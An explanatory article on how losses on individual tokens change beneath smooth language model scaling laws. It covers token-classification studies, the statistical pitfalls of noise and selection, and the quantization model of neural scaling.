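# How loss on individual tokens and examples changes beneath smooth language model scaling laws

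## What does average loss average over?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside the network) so that it gives more probability to the text that comes next. They track progress with the average loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text outside its training set. As models grow or train on more text, the average loss falls along a curve smooth enough to fit with a short formula, called a scaling law. Developers use scaling laws to choose a model's size before training it.

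Average loss is the mean of the losses on a very large number of separate predictions. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues reserved about 660 million tokens for testing in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The scaling law describes only the mean and doesn't determine how the loss on any one prediction changes.

### From one prediction to a loss

Before a model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. Kaplan and colleagues used a list of 50,257 tokens. At each position, the model uses the preceding tokens to assign each token on the list a probability of coming next. A token in context is a particular token together with everything before it. The word "to" after "The kettle began" and the word "to" at the start of a letter are the same token on the list but different tokens in context, and a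 model may predict one well and the other poorly.

The per-token loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability shrinks. Natural logarithms give the loss in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. The loss is also called surprisal. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) call it code length in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, because a compression scheme built on the model's probabilities would need about that many bits to store the token.

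Take the sentence "The kettle began to whistle." with invented but plausible probabilities:

| Token | Probability given to it | Loss in nats | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.06 | 2.81 | 4.06 |
| kettle | 0.0002 | 8.52 | 12.29 |
| began | 0.02 | 3.91 | 5.64 |
| to | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| whistle | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.74 |
| . | 0.40 | 0.92 | 1.32 |
| Mean | | 2.90 | 4.19 |

In every row, the model predicts the next token from the true preceding words, even if it would have guessed some of them wrong. The six losses add up to 17.4 nats, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the whole sentence, about one in 37 million. Researchers often report the exponential of the mean loss, called perplexity. Here it is about 18, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 18 tokens at each step.

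Nearly half of the total comes from "kettle". Doubling its probability from 0.0002 to 0.0004 would lower the mean by 0.12 nats, while predicting "to" with certainty would lower it by less than 0.01. Every token has equal weight in the mean, but hard tokens can lower it far more because their loss has further to fall.

Per-token figures also depend on how the tokenizer splits the text. Scheibner and colleagues convert them to per-character figures before comparing models with different tokenizers. Kaplan and colleagues warn that, for the same reason, some constants in their fits have no fundamental meaning.

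### The scaling law and its axes

The usual form of a scaling law is

L(a) = k·a^(−α) + E

Here L is the aggregate loss, the mean of the per-token losses over held-out text, and a is the scale. The constant k is the size of the shrinking part of the loss at a = 1. The exponent α sets how fast that part shrinks, since each doubling of a multiplies it by 2^(−α). E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor because the text is not fully predictable.

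Three quantities commonly play the part of a:

- Model size, the number of parameters.
- Data, the number of tokens in the training set.
- Training steps, the number of times the training program has updated the parameters.

The step and data axes look alike when a model sees each training text only once, since more steps then mean more data. But points along the step axis are successive saved copies of the model from one training run, while points along the data axis come from separate runs on different amounts of data. For instance, *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) followed one model of 1.5 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens for the step axis, and trained 50 runs on between 1 and 35 billion tokens for the data axis.

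Kaplan and colleagues fitted power laws with no floor to the loss, and found exponents of 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data. Doubling the parameters therefore cuts the loss by about 5%, and multiplying them by ten cuts it by about 16%. They expected the curve to flatten eventually, because the entropy of language is above zero, but saw no sign of this in the range they tested.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) fitted a formula to the losses of more than 400 models. The formula adds a constant floor, a term that shrinks as the model grows, and a term that shrinks as the training data grows. The researchers concluded that developers should increase model size and data in equal proportion, whereas earlier fits had implied growing the model much faster than the data.

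### A smooth mean from three unlike tokens

Suppose a test set contains three tokens in context, and that someone measures their losses in nats at four scales:

| Scale a | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 6.50 | 3.40 | 1.70 | 0.75 |
| Token B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Token C | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Mean | 3.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.25 |

The mean loss follows L(a) = 2·a^(−0.5) + 1 exactly. Token A's probability rises throughout, from 0.0015 to 0.47, and token B's never changes. Token C's probability falls from 0.61 to 0.37, which the bottom row alone does not show.

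The mean does not determine the shapes of the individual curves either. Three other tokens could have losses of 4, 1, 1, 1; 2.5, 2.5, 1, 1; and 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 1.75 across the four scales. Each token's loss drops once and is otherwise constant, but the mean is still 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.25. At each scale, the mean gives one equation for all the unknown token losses, whether there are three or ten million.

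Rates of change average in the same way. If the test set has n tokens and ℓᵢ(a) is the loss on token i at scale a, then

L(a) = (1/n)·Σᵢ ℓᵢ(a), and therefore −dL/da = (1/n)·Σᵢ (−dℓᵢ/da)

The rate at which the mean loss falls is exactly the average of the rates at which the individual token losses fall, with rises counted as negative, because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives. In the table, between scales 16 and 64, token A's loss falls by 0.95, token B's doesn't change, and token C's rises by 0.20, so the mean falls by (0.95 − 0.20)/3 = 0.25. Token B adds two thirds of a nat to the mean at every scale but nothing to its slope, because a token affects the slope only where its own loss is changing.

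Wang and colleagues start from this identity when they ask where the power law comes from. Each token's loss might follow its own power law, tokens might improve at different points along the axis, or the regularity might come from the training procedure and have little to do with the tokens. All three can produce the same aggregate curve, so only measurements below the aggregate can tell them apart. Wang and colleagues argue that tokens improve at different points along the axis, with most of each token's improvement in one localized drop. Kaplan and colleagues had already warned in 2020 that smooth improvement in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability", and compared it to economic growth, whose smooth total does not show the particular inventions behind it.

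### Ways to break the loss down

Researchers can group the same test tokens in several ways, depending on what they want to know, and track the mean loss of each group.

| Group the predictions by | What the separate curves can show |
|---|---|
| Domain, such as web pages or poetry | Which kinds of writing the model predicts badly |
| Document | Which texts a model of a given scale is in the middle of learning to predict |
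| Word type | Whether the gains fall on names, common nouns or grammatical words |
| Position in the text | How far back the model can draw on earlier words |
| Skill | Which pieces of knowledge or procedures the model has acquired |
| Single token in context | When one particular prediction improved, if it did |

If each token in a test set belongs to exactly one group, the aggregate loss is the average of the groups' mean losses, weighted by each group's share of the tokens. Whoever assembles the test set chooses these shares. If a model has a mean loss of 2 nats per token on web pages and 3 on poems, its aggregate loss is 2.1 on a test set that is one tenth poems and the rest web pages, and 2.5 on one that is half poems and half web pages.

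Loss differs between domains. Scheibner and colleagues found much longer code lengths for poems than for web text or Wikipedia. Kaplan and colleagues trained models on web pages linked from Reddit and found that, as model size increased, loss on books, Wikipedia and other web text fell almost in parallel with loss on the training distribution.

The closest evidence about documents comes from training texts. Wang and colleagues estimated when the tokens in each training sample have their main drop in loss, then gave more weight to samples whose drops fell in a chosen part of training. Loss on held-out text fell 11% faster than with the original mixture. This suggests that two documents with the same average loss can differ in how useful they are for training at a given point.

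How hard a type of word is to predict, relative to other types, depends on how much context the model sees. *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing* (2022) broke down the loss of GPT-J, an open model released in 2021, by part of speech while varying the amount of preceding text. Loss generally levelled off at around 16 to 64 tokens of context. Proper nouns were the hardest category with short contexts, but they became easier than common nouns at 162 tokens and kept improving after that, presumably because a long context often already contains the name. The test set had only eight documents and 20,672 tokens, so the exact crossing point is a rough estimate.

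### Loss by position

The most thoroughly studied of these breakdowns is by position in the text. In an appendix, Kaplan and colleagues plotted loss at each of the 1,024 positions in their models' context and found that it falls roughly as a power law in position, so a model predicts better when it has more earlier text to use. Larger models did better at every position except the first, where there is no earlier text. During training, a model learned short-range patterns before longer-range ones.

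Kaplan and colleagues trained some small models on contexts of only eight tokens. These models beat the largest ones on very early tokens because they could devote all their capacity to the opening positions. A model with lower average loss can therefore have higher loss at a given position in the text.

Scheibner and colleagues extended the measurement to about 10,000 characters with four newer models, including OLMo 2 1B and Qwen3 8B. On web text, the loss was still falling slowly at that distance. In the one model they trained themselves, loss at short range came close to its final value early in training, while loss at long range improved much more slowly.

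The meaning of a slope in a curve of loss against token position depends on how the researcher prepared the text. Loss may change with position because the opening of a document is a different kind of writing from its middle. *Forgetting Transformer* (2025), a paper on a modified network architecture, uses a dataset whose makers shifted each sequence by a random amount, so tokens at every position are about equally hard to predict from a given length of context. If loss on this dataset is lower at position 100 than at position 90, the ten most distant tokens must be helping. If the two losses are equal, either those tokens contain nothing useful or the model can't use what they contain, and the curve doesn't show which.

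The pattern also comes more from language than from the method. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports that loss follows a power law plus a constant as a function of position for text and for video frames, but that for images it is highest at the first pixels and near the centre.

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) propose a theory of how loss falls with more training data, based on token position. They write the average loss as the mean of the losses at each context length n. Each context length has its own minimum loss, which is lower for larger n, and its own threshold of training data below which the model cannot reliably use words n tokens back. On their account, average loss falls mainly because more data lets the model use words further back. When they trained small transformers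 on a collection of simple stories, the loss curves for different n looked quite different but roughly matched once rescaled by n. The theory also predicted the slope of the average loss curve well, though so far only on this collection and a set of Wikipedia articles.

### Skills and single tokens

Skill is the hardest way to group tokens, because ordinary text isn't labeled with the abilities needed to predict each word. Artificial data avoids this problem. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a dataset from 500 small puzzles, some common and some rare. Each puzzle asked whether the sum of a different set of three bits was odd or even. Loss on each puzzle dropped at its own scale, while the total loss fell smoothly. For real text, they inferred the groups by clustering predictions according to how each would change the model's parameters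 in training. Loss on most real tokens improved at several scales, which suggests that a single prediction often draws on more than one skill. In that case the groups overlap, and the average loss is no longer a simple weighted sum of the groups' losses.

Only the loss on a single token in its context involves no averaging. Michaud and colleagues recorded this loss on about 10 million test tokens for Pythia, a family of openly released models that differ mainly in size. Losses near zero were by far the most common, and larger models had more of them. Those tokens contributed very little to the mean loss. Most of it came from tokens with losses of around 5 to 10 bits, where the model gave the correct token a probability of roughly 1 in 32 to 1 in 1,024.

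## How do losses on individual tokens change with training and scale?

Whenever someone measures a model's average loss, the model computes the loss on every token along the way. A researcher who wants single-token curves only has to keep those numbers instead of averaging them. The procedure is much the same in every study:

1. Set aside a text that the model will not train on.
2. Run every checkpoint (saved copy of the model) over that text, or every model in a family of different sizes, and store the loss on each token.
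3. Line up the stored losses so that each token in context has its own curve along the scale axis.
4. Fit a straight line or a smooth curve to each token's losses.
5. Sort the tokens into classes, or score them, by the shape of the fit.

The first three steps produce a table of losses with a row for each token and a column for each checkpoint. Wang and colleagues have published theirs, with the curves of a million tokens, so anyone can apply a different fit to the same losses. Researchers have made different choices in the last two steps, and these greatly affect how many tokens count as improving.

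### The spread of losses at one scale

A minority of tokens can account for most of the mean loss. If 60 of 100 tokens have a loss of 0.05 bits, 15 have a loss of 2 bits and 25 have a loss of 7 bits, the mean is 2.08 bits. The 60 easy tokens contribute just over 1% of it and the 25 hard ones contribute 84%. The Pythia models show the same kind of imbalance, with most of the mean coming from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits.

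Michaud and colleagues found this pattern in models with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that convert tokens into the network's internal format. Across the six smaller models, mean loss fell as a power law in size with an exponent of 0.083, close to the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues had found. Michaud and colleagues excluded the largest model from the fit because it did not follow the curve.

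In the artificial puzzles, a model had either solved a given puzzle or not, but losses on real text did not fall into two separate groups. There is therefore no natural gap between learned and unlearned tokens, and any dividing line is partly a matter of choice.

The share of easy tokens can be very large on some kinds of text. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) studies long written-out reasoning. In an experiment with DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, about 55% of tokens had a loss below 0.1, which means that the model gave the correct token a probability of at least 90%. After further training on such text, the share rose to about 75%.

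Researchers have to follow each token separately to see which losses change with scale, because the distribution of losses can stay the same when individual losses change. For example, if one token's loss falls from 6 bits to 2 while another's rises from 2 to 6, the distribution is unchanged.

### Sorting curves into classes

In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) studied losses on individual tokens in OPT, a family of open models from Meta. They used six sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each of which had processed 300 billion tokens of the same training data. They tested the models on the first 2,048 tokens of 50 texts from a collection of books, which gave 102,350 tokens in context. They report similar patterns on Wikipedia and subtitles.

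Their rule uses each token's perplexity, which for a single token is one divided by the probability that the model gave it. They choose a starting checkpoint j, divide the token's perplexity at each later checkpoint i by its perplexity at j, and fit a straight line to the ratios:

PPLᵢ / PPLⱼ = α + β·(i − j)

α is the height of the line at the starting checkpoint, and β is its change per checkpoint. The classes depend on β and its p-value, the probability that random scatter around a level line would produce a slope at least that steep.

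- A token is "upward" if β is above zero and the p-value is below 0.05.
- A token is "downward" if β is below zero and the p-value is below 0.05.
- A token is "stagnated" if it is neither of these and its first and last perplexities are both within 5% of the curve's average.

Xia and colleagues interpret these classes as forgetting, still learning and already learned. About 60% of tokens fit one of them. The loss curves of the other 40% or so fluctuate too much to fit, and Xia and colleagues leave these tokens out of the main analysis.

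When the fit starts at a later checkpoint, the share of stagnated tokens grows and the shares of the other two classes shrink. Xia and colleagues take this to mean that models have learned more of the tokens and are forgetting fewer. That is plausible, but some of the change would happen anyway, because a later start leaves fewer checkpoints. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 16 checkpoints remain after the first 10% of training and 11 remain after the first 40%. To pass the test, the correlation between perplexity and checkpoint number has to exceed about 0.50 with 16 checkpoints and about 0.60 with 11. An equally noisy curve can therefore pass with an early start and fail with a later one.

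Tokens whose loss had levelled off in the 1.3-billion-parameter model after the first 10% of training had also stopped improving in the larger models. But tokens whose loss had levelled off in the 175-billion-parameter model were still improving in the smaller ones. The tokens that stop improving in a large model therefore roughly include those that stop improving in a small one. Most of these tokens were prepositions, determiners, punctuation marks and the later pieces of words that the tokenizer had split.

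Xia and colleagues also plotted each class's curve against the model's overall perplexity instead of the amount of computation. The curves for different sizes then largely overlapped, so a small model late in training and a large model early in training make similar predictions when they have the same average loss. The exception was a group of tokens on which the 1.3-billion-parameter model got worse but the larger models eventually improved.

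Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) used a rule that assigns every token to a class. Their paper, *RHO-1*, is mainly about training on selected tokens, and this classification was its starting point. They trained TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, on a further 15 billion tokens from mathematical web pages. They saved a checkpoint after every billion tokens and measured the loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens.

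Lin and colleagues fitted a straight line to each token's loss across checkpoints and took the difference between the line's last and first values. The fitted loss fell by more than 0.2 for 26% of tokens and rose by more than 0.2 for 12%. They split the rest by whether the token's final loss was above the mean loss at the last checkpoint. Of all tokens, 51% were in the group at or below the mean and 11% were in the group above it.

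The four classes are called "high to low", "low to high", "low to low" and "high to high". These names can mislead, because a token whose loss goes from 8 to 8.3 is classed as "low to high" even though its loss was never low. The shares also come from a model that had already finished its general training, so the 51% of tokens in the "low to low" class include those that TinyLlama could predict before it trained on the mathematical pages. The share of improving tokens could be much larger in a model trained from scratch.

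### Scores in place of classes

In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained a 124-million-parameter model with the design of OpenAI's GPT-2 five times. Each run started from different random parameters and made several passes through the same 5.1 billion tokens of English web text, in a different order. They saved 222 checkpoints per run and recorded the surprisal, in bits, of a million held-out tokens, ten from each of 100,000 passages, without sorting the tokens into classes.

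They then fitted a smooth curve, made of 25 segments, to each token's surprisal and calculated five scores:

- Final surprisal is the token's mean surprisal over the last quarter of training.
- Variability across steps is the standard deviation of its surprisal over the same period.
- Age of acquisition is the point in training, on a logarithmic scale, at which the smooth curve first gets halfway from the surprisal of a random guess to the curve's lowest point.
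- Forgettability is the sum of all the rises along the smooth curve.
- Variability across runs is the average squared distance between the token's smooth curves in the five runs.

A random guess among the roughly 50,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary has a surprisal of about 15.6 bits. If a token's curve has a minimum of 3.6 bits, its age of acquisition is the point where the curve first reaches 9.6 bits, halfway between the two.

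| What the curve does | Xia and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Downward: slope below zero, p < 0.05 | High to low: fitted fall of more than 0.2 (26%) | Age of acquisition |
| Rises | Upward: slope above zero, p < 0.05 | Low to high: fitted rise of more than 0.2 (12%) | Forgettability |
| Stays low | Stagnated: both ends within 5% of the average | Low to low: smaller change, final loss at or below the mean (51%) | Low final surprisal |
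| Stays high | Stagnated: same rule | High to high: smaller change, final loss above the mean (11%) | High final surprisal |
| Wavers | No class (about 40%) | Whichever class the fitted line gives | Variability across steps |

Scores avoid an arbitrary cut-off, but they can make a token look quickly learned when the model hardly learned it. If a token's surprisal barely falls below that of a random guess, the halfway point is also close to a random guess, so the curve crosses it very early. Chang and colleagues examined 122 tokens that were in both the earliest 1% by age of acquisition and the 1% least predictable from the previous four tokens. For 96% of these, the model never improved on random guessing by more than 5%.

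The scores also pick out curves that a single trend would hide. Final surprisal and forgettability had a correlation of 0.62, but 269 tokens were in the top 5% for forgettability and the bottom 5% for final surprisal. Of these, 92% had a sudden rise in surprisal of more than 2.5 bits that the model later reversed. A straight line through such a curve might slope up or down, depending on when the rise happened.

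### Four tokens under two rules

Suppose that four tokens have the following losses, in nats, at five checkpoints, and that the mean loss at the last checkpoint is 2.

| Token | Losses at the five checkpoints | Xia and colleagues' class | Lin and colleagues' class |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.10, 0.08, 0.06, 0.04, 0.02 | Downward | Low to low |
| E | 3.00, 3.02, 2.98, 3.01, 2.99 | Stagnated | High to high |
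| F | 6.0, 6.3, 5.9, 6.4, 6.3 | None | Low to high |
| G | 4.0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | None | High to low |

The loss on token D falls steadily but only slightly. This trend meets Xia and colleagues' test for consistency but not Lin and colleagues' test for size, because a loss that starts at 0.10 can't fall by 0.2. Since a large part of any text has a loss near zero, many tokens can never be classed as "high to low".

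The two groups openly disagree about token E, which the model gives a probability of about 5% throughout. Xia and colleagues would count it as already learned. Lin and colleagues object that a loss can stay level because the token is easy or because it is persistently hard, and they suspect that the hard ones are often inherently unpredictable. Their distinction is useful, but you can't tell from a high, level loss in one model whether a larger model would do better.

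Token F's loss fluctuates around a high value. The fitted line rises by 0.28, which is enough to count as an increase under Lin and colleagues' rule, but the scatter is too great to pass Xia and colleagues' test. Token G's loss falls the most of the four, yet Xia and colleagues' rule leaves it unclassified. The whole drop comes immediately after the first checkpoint, so a straight line fits it badly, and the first value is too far from the average for the token to count as stagnated. The same would happen with 16 checkpoints instead of five. Xia and colleagues' unclassified 40% could therefore include some abrupt learning as well as noise.

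### Noise and checkpoint spacing

Lin and colleagues found that many tokens in the two classes whose loss stayed level overall still had losses that fluctuated throughout training. Most of the tokens with the largest fluctuations came from messy text, such as gibberish, strings of custom symbols, timetables and bibliographic references. The losses on common conjunctions, word endings and punctuation marks in ordinary text sometimes fluctuated too.

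Noise alone can make a token's loss appear to rise or fall. Suppose a token's loss has no trend but varies randomly at each of 16 checkpoints, with a standard deviation of 0.2 nats, about the difference between a probability of 25% and one of 30%. The total change along a fitted line then has a standard error of about 0.16 nats, so the token would be classed as rising or falling about 22% of the time. With half as much noise, this would happen only about 1% of the time. Depending on how noisy the tokens are, the 12% in the "low to high" class could therefore include many that did not really get worse.

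The p-value in Xia and colleagues' rule gives some protection against noise, but less than it appears to. Even if the noise were independent across checkpoints, the test would label one in 20 trendless tokens as upward or downward. The noise is not independent, because each checkpoint is trained from the one before it. Losses at neighbouring checkpoints therefore tend to move together, and a slow drift in one direction can look like a lasting trend.

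Noise is harder to average out when a token's loss is plotted against model size, because each point comes from a separate network. Michaud and colleagues had only one run at each size. They warn that a sharp drop in a token's loss between two sizes might be due to chance, and that telling would require several runs per size.

Checkpoint spacing also affects the results. For the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, Xia and colleagues had a checkpoint every 4,000 steps up to step 38,000 and then mostly every 20,000 steps. Their formula counts checkpoints rather than steps, so a short gap carries as much weight as a long one. They say the uneven spacing should not affect the analysis, which is reasonable for a curve that always moves in one direction. But for a curve that falls and then rises, the spacing can determine whether the fall or the rise dominates the slope.

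Chang and colleagues saved checkpoints at steadily wider intervals, from every 100 steps at the start of training to every 25,000 at the end, so about 50 of the 222 checkpoints fall in the first 1% of training and only about 12 in the last quarter. The checkpoints therefore track losses in detail early on, when they change fastest, but final surprisal and variability across steps are based on about a dozen measurements per token.

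Sparse checkpoints can miss a temporary change in performance. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows the 160-million-parameter Pythia model on a task in which it must choose the right one of two names to complete a sentence. Between steps 1,000 and 5,000, accuracy fell below chance and then recovered, while mean loss on a fixed sample of text fell at every checkpoint, from 3.73 to 2.80. Checkpoints saved only at steps 1,000 and 5,000 would not have shown the drop in accuracy, and neither would the mean loss.

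### Selecting tokens on the curve under study

After sorting tokens into classes, researchers usually plot the average loss curve of each class. If they use the same losses for sorting and plotting, the sorting itself produces part of the result. In that case, the average curve of the "upward" tokens has to rise, because the class contains only tokens with rising losses.

A related problem is regression to the mean. Suppose every token has a true loss of 3 nats, and each measurement adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The 10% of tokens with the highest measured losses at one checkpoint will average about 3.9 nats. At the next checkpoint they will average about 3.0, because the noise that put them in the top group doesn't repeat. The loss on hard tokens appears to fall by 0.9 nats even though no token's true loss has changed.

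The remedy is to choose the tokens with one set of measurements and plot their losses from another. Xia and colleagues partly do this by selecting tokens with the 1.3-billion-parameter model and then following them in the larger ones, which makes their finding about settled tokens stronger than the plots that use the same model to select tokens and measure their losses. A researcher with only one run could classify tokens on every second checkpoint and plot their losses at the others, which would remove any noise that doesn't last from one checkpoint to the next.

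*Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) compares two models that began training with parameters of different sizes, ranking tokens by the average of the two models' losses. Ranking by one model's loss would put tokens on which that model's loss happened to be high at the top, and the other model would seem better on them. Averaging avoids this if the two models are about equally noisy. Most of the difference in mean loss came from large gains on a minority of tokens. The gains were greatest on moderately to highly difficult tokens and smaller on the very hardest, which were typically noisy fragments or rare symbols that neither model could predict.

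### How closely the curves repeat

Repeating the training run is the most direct way to find out how much of a token's curve is noise. Chang and colleagues measured the distance between a token's smoothed curves in two runs and compared it with the distances to other tokens' curves. For the median token, the curve in the other run was closer than the curves of 99.93% of other tokens. Unsmoothed curves gave similar results.

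This is strong evidence that the curves belong to the tokens, but some of the agreement comes simply from their level. An easy token has low surprisal in every run and a hard one has high surprisal, so the match would be fairly close even if every rise and dip were random. The correlations of the separate scores across runs are more informative about shape:

| Score | Correlation between runs |
|---|---|
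| Final surprisal | 0.98 |
| Age of acquisition | 0.84 |
| Forgettability | 0.79 |
| Variability across steps | 0.65 |

Final surprisal repeats almost perfectly across runs, as expected. The 0.79 for forgettability means that long rises in loss tend to happen to the same tokens in each run. The runs went through the training text in different orders, so the passages a model had just seen can't explain a rise that appears at the same stage in all five. Chang and colleagues conclude that some changes become possible only once a model has reached a certain state. The lower figure for late variability suggests that short-term fluctuations depend more on chance.

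Their five runs shared a design, a small size and a training set. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) covered a much wider range, testing more than 1,400 checkpoints on more than 110,000 tokens of English. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, came from two training sets, and included Mamba and RWKV, two alternatives to the transformer design that most language models use. Predictions changed over training in very similar ways in all of them, and three simple measures, including word frequency, accounted for up to 98% of the variation in word-level predictions. This supports a common order of learning, but a pattern across words can be consistent even if the loss curves of many individual tokens are not.

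In the most recent evidence on single tokens, Wang and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model three times and found that the same tokens' losses dropped at similar points in each run. The examples they show are representative cases rather than a random sample. For a larger display from the main run, they divided training into ten intervals and picked five tokens with an especially clear signal from each. The published table of a million loss curves includes less clear cases, and the losses in it sometimes rise as well as fall.

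## How can step-like learning add up to a smooth curve?

Suppose that the loss on every token is level except for a single drop. If all the drops came at the same scale, the average loss would drop there too. The average can fall smoothly only if the drops come at many different scales, and it follows a power law only if they become rarer at larger scales in a particular way. Michaud and colleagues proposed the quantization model to explain why they might. The name alludes to Max Planck's energy quanta, not to storing a model's parameters at lower precision.

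### From skills to a power law

The quantization model rests on three hypotheses:

1. Predicting text takes many separate pieces of knowledge and skills, the quanta. A network has either learned a quantum or it hasn't, and its loss depends only on which quanta it has learned.
2. Some quanta lower the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. Scaling up takes the network further down a fixed list.
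3. The frequency with which predictions need each quantum follows a power law.

A quantum might be a fact, or a procedure such as adding two numbers. Let pₖ be the probability that a randomly chosen prediction needs the kth quantum on the list. The third hypothesis is then

pₖ = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

where α is a positive number and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all k, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. If α is 1, for instance, 61% of predictions need the first quantum, 15% the second and 7% the third.

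To get from frequencies to a loss, Michaud and colleagues assume that each prediction needs only one quantum. They also assume that the average loss on the predictions that need a quantum is b before the network learns it and E afterwards, with the same b and E for every quantum. For a network that has learned the first n quanta, let Rₙ be the share of predictions that need one it hasn't learned. The mean loss is

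Lₙ = E·(1 − Rₙ) + b·Rₙ = E + (b − E)·Rₙ

Rₙ is the sum of all the frequencies after the nth, and an integral gives a good approximation to it:

Rₙ = pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + … ≈ (1/ζ(α+1)) · ∫ k^(−(α+1)) dk, from n to infinity, = n^(−α) / (α·ζ(α+1))

Putting this into the formula for the loss gives

Lₙ ≈ E + [(b − E) / (α·ζ(α+1))] · n^(−α)

This is a power law plus a floor, with the number of learned quanta, n, as the scale. The curve looks smooth because learning one more quantum removes only about α/n of the reducible loss. For α = 0.083 and a network that has already learned 1,000 quanta, the reduction is less than 0.01%, even though the loss on tokens that need the new quantum falls from b to E.

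Michaud and colleagues also tried other assumptions about the losses. If learning a quantum multiplies the probability of the correct token by the same factor every time, the result is still a power law plus a constant. If an unlearned quantum instead has a loss of −log pₖ, as it would for a network that knew only how common each token is, the overall loss has an extra term proportional to n^(−α)·log n. They describe this correction as small because it doesn't affect the exponent when n is very large. But when α is 0.083, n has to be enormous for that to hold. After the network had learned a million quanta, a researcher would still measure an exponent of about 0.05.

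### Exponents for parameters, data and steps

Nobody can count the quanta in a real network, so the theory has to relate n to something measurable. For model size, Michaud and colleagues assume every quantum takes up C parameters. A network with N parameters then has room for N/C quanta, and its reducible loss is proportional to N^(−α).

For data, "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" assumes that a network learns a quantum once the training set contains at least τ examples that need it. A training set of D examples contains about D·pₖ that need quantum k, so the last quantum learned, n, satisfies D·pₙ = τ. Since pₙ is proportional to n^(−(α+1)), n is proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)), and the reducible loss is proportional to D^(−α/(α+1)).

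For training steps, "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" assumes that the time it takes to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency. If the first quantum takes T steps, the nth takes T·n^(α+1). After S steps the network has learned (S/T)^(1/(α+1)) quanta, so loss falls with the same exponent as for data, α/(α+1).

The data exponent is always smaller than the parameter exponent because later quanta are rarer. Each new quantum requires only C more parameters, but the network must see more and more text to encounter τ examples of it.

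The Pythia models' loss fell with an exponent of α = 0.083 in model size, so the predicted exponent for data is 0.083/1.083, or about 0.077. Halving the reducible loss would take about 4,200 times as many parameters or about 8,500 times as much data. The data factor, 2^(1/α + 1), is exactly twice the parameter factor, 2^(1/α), for any α. These figures treat the whole loss as reducible. If part of it cannot be reduced, the exponent for the rest is higher and both factors are smaller.

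Measurements don't clearly support the predicted relation between the parameter and data exponents. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of 0.076 for parameters, which would imply 0.071 for data, but they measured 0.095. Michaud and colleagues found exponents between 0.037 and 0.06 for training steps in the Pythia models, below the predicted 0.077. They also plotted pairs of exponents from many earlier studies and judged them too messy to support or contradict the theory.

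### Five hundred puzzles

Michaud and colleagues designed their dataset of parity puzzles to satisfy all three hypotheses. Each input is a string of 600 bits. One of the first 500 is switched on, and its position identifies the puzzle to solve. The answer is the parity (odd or even) of three of the other 100 bits. The kth most common puzzle appears with frequency proportional to k^(−1.4), so α is 0.4. The networks had one hidden layer of between 10 and 500 neurons, and the training sets ranged from 10,000 to 5 million examples.

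The loss on each puzzle drops abruptly because a network can only guess until it finds the right three bits. The loss on common puzzles generally drops first, and the mean loss over all 500 falls along a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes, as a power law does. A smooth scaling law can therefore consist of abrupt changes, at least in data made for the purpose.

The exponents matched less well. The theory predicts 0.29 for training steps, but the measured value was about 0.45. Michaud and colleagues found that the time to learn a puzzle scaled as its frequency to the power −0.81 instead of −1, so the network learned rare puzzles sooner than they had assumed. Correcting for this would raise the predicted exponent to only about 0.35, which explains part of the gap.

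The finite number of puzzles probably explains some of the rest. The derivation assumes infinitely many quanta, so there is always a long tail left to learn. With only 500 puzzles, the loss falls faster than a power law. Plotted against the number of puzzles learned, the loss curve should have a slope of about 0.52 after 10 puzzles and 0.85 after 100, whereas with infinitely many puzzles the slope would be 0.4 throughout.

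In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) kept the same puzzles but replaced the network with a simpler model that they could solve on paper. Each puzzle's solution is built into the model as a ready-made function, and training only adjusts how strongly the model uses it. That strength is the product of two parameters, so growth in one speeds up growth in the other, and each skill follows an S-shaped curve over time. A skill that is half as common follows the same curve at half the speed.

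The exponents are the same as in the quantization model, α for parameters and α/(α+1) for data and steps, so the derivation works even if individual skills don't switch on instantly. Nam and colleagues also calculated the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation, defined as parameters times steps, between the two. Learning N skills takes about N^(α+1) steps, so the computation grows as N^(α+2). Since the loss falls as N^(−α), its exponent for computation is α/(α+2). For α = 0.083 this is about 0.04, roughly half the exponent for parameters or steps alone.

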